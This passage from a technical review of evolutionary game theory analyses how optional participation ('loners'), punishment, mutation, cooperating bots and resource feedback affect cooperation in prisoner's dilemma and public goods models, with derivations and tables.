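| $\beta$ | $\rho_{DC}$ | $\rho_{LD}$ | $\rho_{CL}$ | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 32.1% | 35.2% | 32.7% |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 20.8% | 15.9% | 63.3% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 14.3% | 13.3% | 72.4% |
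| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 21.6% | 21.6% | 56.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

With $\beta = 0$, payoffs have no effect and each strategy has a share of 1/3. As $\beta$ rises, takeovers by defectors and loners become nearly certain first, because their payoff leads are sizeable from the start. The cooperators' takeover lags because its first steps depend on payoff leads of order $1/N$, which players notice only when $\beta$ is well above $N$. Then two cooperators always take over, and a single one does so half the time, so the shares approach 1/4 for cooperators, 1/4 for defectors and 1/2 for loners.

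Traulsen and Hauert obtain the same limiting shares for the public goods game with loners. They assume only that full groups face a dilemma and that the loner payoff lies between the payoffs for general defection and general cooperation, so the multiplication factor can be above or below 2. In a large population, this difference determines whether all three strategies keep cycling or only loners remain. It has no effect here because the population moves only along the edges of the triangle, where the pair game and the group game have the same circuit. The limiting shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 are therefore not evidence that a population could sustain all three strategies at once.

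Increasing $N$ at fixed $\beta$ has the opposite effect from increasing $\beta$ at fixed $N$:

| Players, with $\beta = 10$ | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.3% | 13.3% | 72.4% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 5.8% | 87.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 95.6% |

The loners' share approaches 100%, in line with the result for an infinite population. But the calculation for 10,000 players may require random switches to be as rare as one in a hundred million events. It does not cover a large population in which people keep trying new strategies.

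### Finite populations with groups and punishment

At moderate imitation strengths, the group game can be more favorable to cooperators. Hauert and colleagues considered 100 players, groups of five, $M = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$. A player copied another with a probability that rose linearly with the other's payoff. With only cooperators, defectors and loners, the population spent 39% of its time as all cooperators, 13% as all defectors and 48% as all loners. These figures differ from 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 because selection was far from its strong limit. A single defector took over cooperators with probability 0.08, a single loner took over defectors with probability 0.25, and a single cooperator took over loners with probability 0.07. The inverses of these rounded probabilities, scaled to sum to 100%, give about 41%, 13% and 46%, close to the reported percentages.

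They were mainly interested in a fourth type, the punisher, who contributes and also pays to fine defectors. With all four types available, the population spent 72% of its time as all punishers. When they removed the option to stay out, it spent practically all its time as all defectors. Punishers can't invade a population of defectors, since they would have to pay to fine nearly everyone. They can invade loners, because there are no defectors to punish and a single punisher earns the same as the loners, just as a single cooperator does.

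For very strong imitation, Traulsen and Hauert find that punishers get a share of $(N+2)/(N+8)$ and the other three types get $2/(N+8)$ each. With 100 players, that is 94% and about 2% each. Punishers last so long because only cooperators can replace them, and a lone cooperator takes over with probability only $1/N$, since cooperators and punishers earn the same when there are no defectors. The same shares would hold in the pair game if the fine were somewhat larger than $r$, because the takeover probabilities between each pair of types would be the same.

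So loners contribute much more to cooperation when a strategy that can resist defectors is able to replace them. Cooperators also get regular chances to return in the three-strategy game, but they can't resist defectors when they do.

### When cooperators outnumber defectors

Jeong and colleagues asked when cooperators get a larger long-run share than defectors. Their players reproduce instead of imitating, but their fitness is $e^{\beta\pi}$, which gives the same fixation probabilities as the Fermi rule. In the rare-switch limit, at most two strategies are present at once, so the long-run shares are also the same.

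If imitation is very weak, each strategy's share differs from one third in proportion to its total lead over the other two, added up along the two edges that it shares with them. The totals are $-(rN+1)$ for cooperators against defectors, $(R-\sigma)(N-2)/2$ for cooperators against loners and $(P-\sigma)(N-2)/2$ for defectors against loners. With $R-P = 1$, cooperators come out ahead of defectors when

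$$2(rN+1) < \frac{N-2}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r < \frac{N-6}{4N}.$$

For large populations this condition becomes $r < 1/4$, which Jeong and colleagues write as a cost below one fifth of the benefit. The loner payoff drops out because raising it hurts cooperators and defectors equally.

This result takes $\beta$ to zero first, at a fixed population size. Letting $N$ grow first, at a fixed $\beta$, gives a different answer. The probabilities then approach

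$$\rho_{DC} \to 1-e^{-\beta r}, \qquad \rho_{LD} \to 1-e^{-\beta\sigma},$$

and the other way round each approaches zero. Cooperators are ahead when loners displace defectors more reliably than defectors displace cooperators, which requires $\sigma > r$. Jeong and colleagues reach the same condition for strong selection. (They print the relevant ratio as $\rho_{CD}/\rho_{DC}$, where $\rho_{LD}/\rho_{DC}$ must be meant.)

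The order in which $\beta$ goes to zero and $N$ goes to infinity matters because the outcome depends on $\beta N$. When this product is far below 1, newcomers succeed or fail almost entirely by chance, and payoffs change the odds only slightly. When it is far above 1, a strategy at a steady disadvantage almost never succeeds. With $r = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, for example, cooperators outnumber defectors in a large population if $\beta$ goes to zero first, but defectors outnumber cooperators if $N$ goes to infinity first.

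The worked case meets both conditions, since 0.2 is below both 0.235 and 0.3. But with 100 players, defectors are ahead when $\beta$ lies between about 0.03 and 0.2, so meeting the condition at both extremes does not guarantee the same result in between. In the two well-mixed examples that Jeong and colleagues plot, the leading strategy changes only once as selection gets stronger, but they find two reversals for players on a ring.

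A lead can also be negligible. At $\beta = 100$ in the worked case, cooperators and defectors each have 21.6%, and the cooperators' lead appears only at around the ninth decimal place.

### Several kinds of loner

Jeong and colleagues also allow $n$ kinds of loner with the same payoff. This is equivalent to having one kind of loner that random switches introduce $n$ times as often. For weak selection and large $N$, the condition for cooperators to outnumber defectors becomes $r < n/4$, so two kinds of loner are enough for any $r$ below 1/2. For strong selection, two kinds are enough whenever $\sigma$ exceeds $P$. Loners then replace defectors twice as often as defectors replace cooperators.

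They describe the dilemma as completely resolved when $n$ is infinite, meaning only that cooperators outnumber defectors whenever $R > P$. In the worked case, adding a second kind of loner cuts the defectors' share from 13% to 7% but raises the cooperators' share only from 14% to 15%. With infinitely many kinds, the cooperators' share would still be just 16%, and loners would make up the rest. Adding more kinds of loner shortens the periods of defection but doesn't make it much easier for a lone cooperator to start spreading.

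They also combine loners with fixed neighbours by placing players on a ring, where a random player dies and the two neighbours compete to fill the gap. Under weak selection in a large population, cooperators outnumber defectors if the cost is below 1/2 of the benefit with the ring alone, 1/5 with loners alone, and 7/11 with both. Since 7/11 is less than 1/2 + 1/5, they conclude that there is no synergy. But the comparison depends on the scale. In terms of $r$, the thresholds are 1, 1/4 and 7/4, and 7/4 is more than 1 + 1/4. Their result for strong selection is better evidence that the mechanisms can work against each other. Cooperators outnumber defectors when $c < \sigma$ in the well-mixed population, but when $c < B/2$ on the ring (both in unscaled payoffs), so a game can meet the first condition and fail the second.

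### Adding a commitment before the game

Song and Han use the rare-switch limit and the Fermi rule to study a two-stage game. Two players first decide whether to accept a commitment, which takes effect only if both accept and costs each of them a fee. They then cooperate, defect or exit, and their choice can depend on whether the commitment is in force. This gives 18 strategies. The population has 100 players, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $r = 1$.

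The option to exit made players somewhat more willing to commit than in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but it didn't lead them to cooperate. When committing had any cost, cooperation fell to nearly zero and exit became common, especially when its payoff was high. The harsh dilemma probably accounts for much of this. With the same $N$, $\beta$ and $r$, and $\sigma = 0.3$, the plain three-strategy game gives only 9% cooperators, with 47% defectors and 43% loners.

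Song and Han then added rewards from an institution. Under a strict rule, only players who committed and cooperated received a reward. With an exit payoff of 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to turn a mostly defecting population into a mostly cooperating one. Under a flexible rule, anyone who committed and did not defect received a reward, including players who committed and then exited. A higher exit payoff then led more players to exit and fewer to cooperate. But the flexible rule could produce higher total payoffs when the exit payoff was high and the reward budget was small, because it did not push players into a game that was worth little more than staying out.

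### A ceiling that loners can break

*The Cooperation Ceiling* proves that when players have only two actions and imitate under the Fermi rule or the Moran process, cooperators average at most half the population in the long run. The theorem assumes that every defector earns more than every cooperator in any mixed population, and that random switches favour neither action. It holds for any population size, imitation strength and rate of random switches, even if players have different payoffs.

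The proof compares the real process with one in which all players earn the same payoff. Giving everyone the payoff of the poorest defector raises the cooperators' payoffs and does not raise the defectors', so it cannot reduce cooperation. Each action averages one half in the equal-payoff process because the labels "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable, so cooperation averages at most one half in the real process.

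In the two-strategy prisoner's dilemma, the limit is generous. With rare switches, the ratio of cooperators to defectors is

$$\frac{x}{y} = \frac{\rho_{CD}}{\rho_{DC}} = e^{-\beta(rN+1)},$$

which is about $10^{-91}$ in the worked case. The theorem has more bite in public goods games where the multiplication factor exceeds the group size. Contributing then pays for each player individually, yet imitators still drift towards defection because defectors in the same group always earn more. Players who instead compare their payoff with what they would earn by switching can exceed one half in such games.

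The proof doesn't cover a third action, and the limit fails once loners are available. In the pair game with loners, defectors still earn more than cooperators in every mixed population. Suppose the dilemma is very mild, with $r = 0.001$, while $N = 100$, $\beta = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.3$ as before. A lone defector takes over a population of cooperators with probability 0.105 instead of 0.88, and the other two steps of the circuit are unchanged. The long-run shares are 58% cooperators, 6% defectors and 35% loners. Without loners, the same formula would give cooperators less than 0.002%. Defectors still eventually replace cooperators when only those two types are present, but loners soon replace the defectors, and cooperators can then return and persist for a long time.

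## Adding random strategy changes, bots or changing payoffs

In a finite population, rare random switches brought cooperation back from time to time. Random switches can also be added to the equations for a large population. The all-loner state is sensitive to small additions like this because cooperators, defectors and loners all earn the same there. Figures without a named source again come from the equations.

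### A steady supply of random switches

Suppose that each player, at a small rate $\mu$, drops their strategy and picks one of the three at random. This adds a mutation term to each equation:

$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j x_i x_j \tanh\frac{\beta(\pi_i-\pi_j)}{2} + \mu\left(\frac{1}{3}-x_i\right).$$

With $\mu = 0.001$ and 1,000 players, about one player per unit of time makes a random choice, and a third of these choices leave the player's strategy unchanged.

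Near the all-loner corner, $x$ and $y$ are small, so cooperators and defectors each gain about $\mu/3$ from random switches. Keeping only the largest imitation terms, the worked case becomes

$$\dot{x} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,x(0.7x-0.5y)+\frac{\mu}{3}, \qquad \dot{y} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,y(0.9x-0.3y)+\frac{\mu}{3}.$$

At a rest point, imitation must remove cooperators and defectors as fast as random switches supply them. The two losses are then equal, and writing $x = ay$ gives $0.7a^2-1.4a+0.3 = 0$. The root that works is $a \approx 0.244$. (At the other root, 1.76, defectors would earn more than loners and imitation would add to their numbers.) Putting this value back into the second equation gives

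$$x \approx 0.70\sqrt{\mu/\beta}, \qquad y \approx 2.88\sqrt{\mu/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 10$, solving the full equations gives almost the same values for small $\mu$:

| $\mu$ | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 96.4% |
| 0.01 | 2.2% | 9.0% | 88.8% |
| 0.1 | 7.4% | 27.1% | 65.5% |

The square root comes from the tie at the corner. Imitation removes participants at a rate proportional to the square of their share, so it removes the first few very slowly. Without loners, defectors always earn 0.2 more than cooperators, and cooperators would settle at 0.07% with $\mu = 0.001$ and random choices between the two remaining strategies. Loners raise the cooperators' share about tenfold, though it stays tiny. At the rest point with $\mu = 0.001$, cooperators still earn the least, averaging 0.291 compared with 0.298 for defectors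 and 0.300 for loners.

The rest point is locally stable. Linearising the two equations around it gives the eigenvalues, which describe how small deviations change over time:

$$\left(-0.39 \pm 0.45i\right)\sqrt{\beta\mu}.$$

Deviations shrink because the real part is negative, and the imaginary part makes the population spiral in. With $\mu = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10$, deviations shrink by a factor of $e$ about every 26 units of time. Populations that start elsewhere return towards the corner, with defectors as most of the participants, as they did without mutation, and then settle at the same mixture. So a small $\mu$ replaces the unstable state, which attracted every mixed population, with an ordinary stable one.

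Random fluctuations can still overwhelm this balance. With the earlier noise terms added, the defectors' share has a standard deviation of roughly $0.72/\sqrt{N\mu}$ times its mean. For 1,000 players and $\mu = 0.001$, that is about 2 percentage points around a mean of 2.9%. The estimate is reliable only when $N\mu$ is well above 1, and in this example it equals 1.

### What other work on mutation adds

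Most published results on mutation in this game cover either very rare mutations or very weak selection. *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (Antal, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) treats weak selection at any mutation probability $u$, for large populations in which $\beta N$ is still far below 1. All strategies then stay close to equal shares, and the question is which one is slightly more common.

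Their answer combines two scores for each strategy. The first, $L_k$, measures how well strategy $k$ does in pairwise takeovers, which matter when mutation is rare. The second, $H_k$, compares its payoff against an equal mix of all strategies with the population average, which matters when mutation is frequent. Strategy $k$ is more common than strategy $j$ if $L_k+NuH_k > L_j+NuH_j$. For the payoffs used here,

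$$L_C-L_D = \frac{1-4r}{3}, \qquad H_D-H_C = \frac{2r}{3},$$

so cooperators outnumber defectors when

$$Nu < \frac{1-4r}{2r}.$$

The loner payoff cancels. As $u$ goes to zero, the condition becomes $r < 1/4$, which agrees with the earlier result for rare switches. In the worked case, the threshold is $Nu = 0.5$. In an example with cooperators, defectors and loners where $r = 1/8$, Antal and colleagues find the reversal at $Nu = 2$, which matches the formula. Their loners earn less than mutual defectors, but this doesn't affect the comparison. In their version of pairwise imitation, one of the two players always copies the other. Under the rule used here, players with equal payoffs copy only half the time, so random switches have twice the effect and the threshold for the worked case falls to $N\mu = 0.25$.

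More frequent mutation therefore hurts cooperators relative to defectors, because it keeps all three strategies present and gives defectors a steady supply of cooperators to exploit.

Song and Han defend the rare-switch method by pointing out that it often works even when mutation rates are not very small. In the plain three-strategy game, its accuracy depends on the quantity being estimated. For 10,000 players and $\beta = 10$, the method gave about 96% loners and nearly equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. The mutation equations with $\mu = 0.001$ give a similar share of loners, but four times as many defectors as cooperators.

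In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009) argue that random exploration rates above 10% are reasonable for human behaviour, because about a fifth of players contribute in compulsory public goods experiments even though defection is dominant. They use random exploration to represent everything that imitation leaves out, including emotion and attempts to outguess others. In their simulations of a compulsory group game, defectors outnumbered cooperators at every mutation rate. When they added players who punish defectors, cooperators prevailed at high mutation rates, because random switching kept enough punishers in the population to lower defectors' payoffs. The pair game has no punishers, and cooperators make up less than 8% of its population even at $\mu = 0.1$.

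Mutation can also have different effects in related games. For rock-paper-scissors games, *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015) reports stable cycles of fixed size at small mutation rates. For the mutation patterns it examines, these cycles occur when the mutation rate $\mu$ is below $\epsilon/(3m)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how far the game is from zero-sum and $m$ is the number of permitted kinds of mutation. The cycles surround a rest point that exists even without mutation, whereas the pair game with loners has no interior rest point.

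On a lattice, random strategy changes (mutation) can destroy cooperation that would otherwise last. Takesue simulated players who could rely on an individual solution, with $T = 1.6$, $S = -0.16$ and an individual payoff of 0.38. Cooperators could take over the whole lattice without mutation, but at a mutation rate of only 0.0001, new defectors spread through the cooperative clusters and the individual solution came to dominate.

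### Cooperating bots

Sharma and colleagues add bots that never change strategy and study how they affect the ordinary players, who don't know that the bots are there. There are $\rho$ bots per ordinary player, so $\rho = 0.2$ means 20 bots per 100 ordinary players. The shares $x$, $y$ and $z$ cover only the ordinary players, so they still add up to 1.

If all the bots cooperate, the average payoffs become

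$$\pi_C = \frac{x-ry+\sigma z+\rho}{1+\rho}, \qquad \pi_D = \frac{(1+r)(x+\rho)+\sigma z}{1+\rho}, \qquad \pi_L = \sigma.$$

With $p$ for the Fermi function, the equations are

$$\dot{x} = \frac{2}{1+\rho}\big[(x+\rho)y\,p(\pi_C-\pi_D)+(x+\rho)z\,p(\pi_C-\pi_L)-xy\,p(\pi_D-\pi_C)-xz\,p(\pi_L-\pi_C)\big],$$

$$\dot{y} = \frac{2}{1+\rho}\big[xy\,p(\pi_D-\pi_C)+yz\,p(\pi_D-\pi_L)-(x+\rho)y\,p(\pi_C-\pi_D)-yz\,p(\pi_L-\pi_D)\big],$$

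and $\dot{z} = -\dot{x}-\dot{y}$. The bots appear in $x+\rho$ wherever a player copies a cooperator, but they are absent from the terms in which a cooperator copies someone else.

With bots in a population of loners, a single cooperator earns $\rho(1-\sigma)/(1+\rho)$ more than the loners, and a single defector earns even more, so the all-loner state is no longer a rest point.

Suppose the loners have disappeared. Subtracting the payoffs gives

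$$\pi_D-\pi_C = \frac{r(x+y+\rho)}{1+\rho} = r,$$

so the bots do nothing to reduce the defectors' lead. The shares stop changing when equal numbers switch in each direction:

$$(x+\rho)\,p(-r) = x\,p(r).$$

Under the Fermi rule $p(r)/p(-r) = e^{\beta r}$, and therefore

$$x = \frac{\rho}{e^{\beta r}-1}.$$

If this exceeds 1, cooperators keep gaining until every ordinary player cooperates. That happens when

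$$\beta r \le \ln(1+\rho).$$

Weak imitation helps cooperation because players can copy the cooperative bots, but the bots never copy anyone. If $\beta$ is close to zero, players copy almost regardless of payoff, and a meeting between a defector and a bot can only turn the defector into a cooperator. Defectors still earn more, and as $\beta$ rises, players respond more strongly to this difference, until having the bots as extra models no longer makes up for it.

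The next table applies the equations to the worked case.

| Bots per ordinary player, $\rho$ | Largest $\beta$ with full cooperation | Cooperators at $\beta = 10$ | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 4.8% | 74.3% | 21.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.35 | 9.4% | 90.6% | 0 |
| 1 | 3.47 | 15.7% | 84.3% | 0 |

Sharma and colleagues plot the outcome against imitation strength for the same $r$ and the same three values of $\rho$. They report high cooperation when imitation is weak and mostly defection when it is strong, which fits the formula. They also say cooperators can take over the whole population at $\beta = 10$. By the formula, this requires $r$ below 0.07 even with as many bots as ordinary players, so it can happen only in very mild dilemmas.

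The formula for $x$ doesn't apply to the first row at $\beta = 10$. With so few bots, defectors among themselves would earn only 0.23, less than the loner payoff, so loners come back. Loners persist whenever

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho} < \frac{\sigma(1-e^{-\beta r})}{1+r}.$$

At $\beta = 10$, this means fewer than about 28 bots per 100 ordinary players. The population then settles where defectors earn $\sigma$ and the switches between each pair of strategies cancel. With $\rho = 0.2$, the shares approach 60% defectors and 40% loners as imitation becomes very strong. Sharma and colleagues therefore overstate the result for this case when they say that defectors dominate the entire population under strong imitation. Their threshold for full cooperation still holds, because defectors earn far more than loners at that threshold.

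For very small $\rho$, the cooperators' share is roughly $\sqrt{\rho\sigma/[\beta r(1+r)]}$, another square root. At $\beta = 10$, one bot per 100 ordinary players gives about 3% cooperators and 11% defectors.

At the strength estimated from the student experiment, $\beta \approx 0.96$, 21 bots per 100 ordinary players would bring full cooperation if players with equal payoffs were equally likely to copy each other. In the experiment, however, cooperators switched more readily than defectors. With the switching rates fitted to the students, full cooperation would take at least 71 bots per 100 ordinary players, even if defectors had no payoff advantage.

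The mechanism doesn't depend on loners. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* reports that in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with 500 players and $r = 0.1$, bots raise cooperation only when the imitation strength $\beta$ is below about 100. For equal numbers of bots and ordinary players, the formula gives 58% cooperators at $\beta = 10$ and 0.7% at $\beta = 50$, so it also predicts the effect to vanish in this range. The comparison is rough because only 90% of the bots in that study cooperated.

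### Defecting, loner and random bots

Sharma and colleagues find that bots that always defect or always stay out have no effect on cooperation in a well-mixed population. The ordinary cooperators still die out, though the bots can change the rest of the outcome.

Defecting bots keep some ordinary players defecting, because loners sometimes copy them. In the worked case with $\rho = 0.2$ and $\beta = 10$, the ordinary players settle at about 15% defectors and 85% loners. If $\beta\sigma \le \ln(1+\rho)$, which here means $\beta$ below about 0.6, everyone defects, although a loner would earn more. The same effect produces full cooperation with cooperating bots, so weak imitation favours whichever strategy the bots play.

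Loner bots leave everyone a loner, but they make that state stable. Without bots, any group of cooperators among loners, however small, could set off a large burst of participation. With loner bots, when almost everyone is a loner, participants have more loners to copy than there are loners who might copy them. Their numbers therefore shrink at the rate $\rho/(1+\rho)$, in the time units of the equations above, and a small enough group of cooperators dies out before its payoff advantage can help it.

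The last type of bot chooses each of the three actions with equal probability. When $\beta$ is zero, the equations reduce to a mutation term proportional to $1/3-x_i$, so the bots pull every share towards one third. Sharma and colleagues find that these bots promote cooperation less than bots that always cooperate.

On a lattice, loner bots had a larger effect. Sharma and colleagues placed bots at random on a 100 by 100 grid, where players interacted with and copied only their four neighbours. With $r = 0.5$, $\beta = 10$ and bots on 40% of the sites, loners eliminated the defectors, and cooperators then spread into areas held by loners. With bots on half the sites, the defectors still disappeared, but loner bots enclosed the groups of cooperators and stopped them from spreading. Cooperation was therefore highest at an intermediate number of bots. When imitation was weak, the bots did not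 help cooperators, and loners took over.

### Payoffs that respond to the environment

Stella and Bauso (2021), in *The Impact of Irrational Behaviours in the Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, an earlier version of their 2023 article, let the payoffs change with a shared resource. Its state $n$ runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). At $n = 1$ the game is the usual one. At $n = 0$ the payoffs of cooperators and defectors trade places, so cooperation becomes the better choice, and in between the payoffs are a weighted average. The resource changes at the rate

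$$\dot{n} = n(1-n)[(1+\lambda)x-1],$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means that cooperators restore it more effectively. It recovers when cooperators make up more than $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the population.

In the main example, $R = 3$, $S = 0$, $T = 5$, $P = 1$, the loner payoff is 2 and $\lambda = 2$. Under the replicator equation, populations without loners oscillate around one third cooperators and two thirds defectors, which Stella and Bauso list as a rest point. They place the centre of these oscillations at another of the listed rest points, with 33% cooperators and 44% defectors, but that mixture contains 22% loners.

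They describe the state with only loners and a depleted resource as the only stable one, but the higher-order terms indicate that it is unstable. The usual linear test is inconclusive for the strategies there. When $n$ is close to zero, cooperators earn $3x-y$ more than loners and defectors earn $x-2y$ more. Cooperators always earn more than defectors, so the ratio of defectors to cooperators falls until cooperators also earn more than loners and start to spread. This is slow because all the payoff differences are tiny, and a simulation could easily end before cooperators spread.

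Stella and Bauso then replace the replicator equation with what they call pairwise comparison dynamics, under which all populations settle at about 33% cooperators, 37% defectors and 30% loners, with $n \approx 0.51$. Instead of copying someone, a player using strategy $i$ switches to $j$ at the rate

$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_k x_k\,[a_{jk}-a_{ik}]_+,$$

where $a_{ik}$ is the payoff of $i$ against $k$ and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The player compares the strategies opponent by opponent and counts only the gains. A loner who considers cooperating thinks of the profit from meeting cooperators and ignores the loss from meeting defectors. Stella and Bauso link this to prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh risky choices.

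This rule produces coexistence without any help from the environment. With the fixed payoffs of the worked case, it gives

$$\dot{x} = x(0.7z-0.2x-0.7y), \qquad \dot{y} = 0.2x(x+y)+0.9xz-0.3y^2,$$

which have a stable rest point at about 11% cooperators, 43% defectors and 46% loners. Cooperators average only 0.16 there, but loners keep becoming cooperators because they disregard the losses. The contrast between the two versions is therefore mostly due to the revision rule, while the feedback determines how many cooperators there are. When $n$ can rest between 0 and 1, their share has to be $1/(1+\lambda)$, whatever the payoffs.

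### Players who consider only some of the strategies

In the hypergame model of Zhang and colleagues, players differ in which strategies they can consider. One player may choose between cooperating and staying out, written $\{C,L\}$, and another between defecting and staying out, $\{D,L\}$. Two players meet repeatedly. At each step, one of them picks another strategy from their own set, works out what it would have earned against the partner's current choice, and switches with a probability given by the Fermi function. The strength $w$ in this function measures how closely players attend to their own possible payoffs, not how they imitate others. The sets spread more slowly, following the replicator equation, based on the average payoffs from these long encounters.

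Two $\{C,L\}$ players do well together because neither can defect. If a cooperator gives up $c$ to provide $b$ and a loner gets $\delta$, both players cooperate for a fraction

$$v_{CC} = \frac{3e^{2g}+e^g}{3e^{2g}+10e^g+3}, \qquad g = w(b-c-\delta),$$

of the time. This is 1/4 when $w = 0$ and approaches 1 as $w$ grows. When such a player meets a defector, a larger $w$ also makes them stop cooperating sooner. Strong responses to payoffs therefore help cooperation here, whereas strong imitation undermines it when there are cooperating bots. The reason is that players respond to a particular partner over many rounds, which random one-off meetings rule out.

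With only the three two-strategy sets available, Zhang and colleagues find that $\{D,L\}$ mostly takes over when $w = 0.1$. When players can hold any of the seven possible sets, those who can only stay out prevail at that strength. For strong introspection, they report that the population consistently moves to $\{C,L\}$. Their payoffs for $b = 2$, $c = 1$, $\delta = 0.25$ and $w = 10$ imply an exception:

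| Own set | Against $\{C,D\}$ | Against $\{C,L\}$ | Against $\{D,L\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{C,D\}$ | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| $\{C,L\}$ | 0.167 | 0.999 | 0.125 |
| $\{D,L\}$ | 0.474 | 0.425 | 0.243 |

In a population made up almost entirely of $\{D,L\}$ players, newcomers with either of the other sets earn less than the residents, so neither set can spread. If only $\{C,L\}$ and $\{D,L\}$ are present, $\{C,L\}$ takes over only when it starts with more than about 17% of the population.
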